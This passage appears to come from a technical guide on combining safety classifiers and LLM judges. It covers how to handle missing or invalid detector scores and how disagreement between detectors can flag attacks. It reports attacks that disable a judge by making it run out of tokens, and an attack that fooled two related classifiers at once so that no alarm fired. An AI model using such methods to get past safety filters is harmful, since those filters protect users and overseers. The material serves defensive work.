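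The empty replies caused no error message. Leong's software recorded each one as 1.0, the most unsafe score, so in an early screening several models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. If the software had recorded them as 0, it would have passed every harmful prompt.

Such a default is most harmful when the second classifier multiplies odds, because one score near 0 can outweigh the rest. On a test set that is half unsafe, if the judge in the chemistry case returns nothing and the software records 0.001, the probability that the reply is unsafe falls from 99% to 7%.

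So a missing score should stay missing until the second classifier deals with it. *PRISM* (2026), which uses a language model to check reasoning step by step, marks any output it can't parse as a failed verification, then assigns a fixed fallback score. The mark is worth copying because it lets a team count failures, but the fixed score has the problem just described. A safer procedure for a combiner is:

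1. Check that every score is a number in the expected range. Two of Leong's stored scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 5.0 and 1945.0.
2. If a score is missing or invalid, try again with a higher token or time limit.
3. If that fails, use a version of the second classifier fitted without that detector, with its own threshold.
4. If too few detectors remain, hold the reply or send it to a person.

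The separate version in step 3 matters even when the default looks neutral. In the two-detector example, if a missing detector's score is filled in with the average safe score, the remaining detector must exceed 3.29 on its own, which catches 4% of unsafe replies. Giving it a separate threshold of 2.33 catches 20%. The weights may also change. If stacking has split the weight between two near-copies and one fails, the other should get their combined weight. With seven detectors, there are 126 ways for some but not all scores to be missing, so it makes sense to prepare separate versions for the common ones and send the rest to step 4.

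A missing score can be evidence about whether a reply is safe. Leong estimated that o3 needed 46 tokens to give a valid response half the time on simple harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with text added by an automated attack. At 80 tokens, the fitted curve implies a valid score for over 99% of the harmless prompts, whereas o3 returned one for 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. A team should measure how often each detector fails on safe and unsafe replies separately, and can give the second classifier an extra input that records the failure. An attacker who can make a judge run out of tokens can disable it, so the fallback rule needs testing as carefully as the main one.

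### Disagreement as a warning

A large gap between two detectors' scores can reveal an attack on one of them. Leong took 49 attacked prompts that one classifier scored as safe and compared its scores with those of Llama Guard 3, which the attack hadn't targeted. The alarm threshold was the gap that 5% of clean prompts exceeded. The gap exceeded the threshold on 37 of the 49 prompts (76%), compared with 12% when Leong added random text of the same length instead.

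The disagreement alarm gives no warning when both detectors agree. Leong also compared two language models on 50 harmful prompts, some of which included text designed to fool a different classifier. The models gave average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, and the alarm fired once. The missing alarms are harmless if the second classifier also uses the scores, because two high scores are enough to block a prompt. But agreement can also mean that an attack has fooled both detectors. Leong attacked two closely related classifiers at once, starting from 13 prompts that both scored as unsafe. Afterwards, both scored six of them as safe. The second classifier has no sign of such an attack, because both scores are low and there is no large gap between them.
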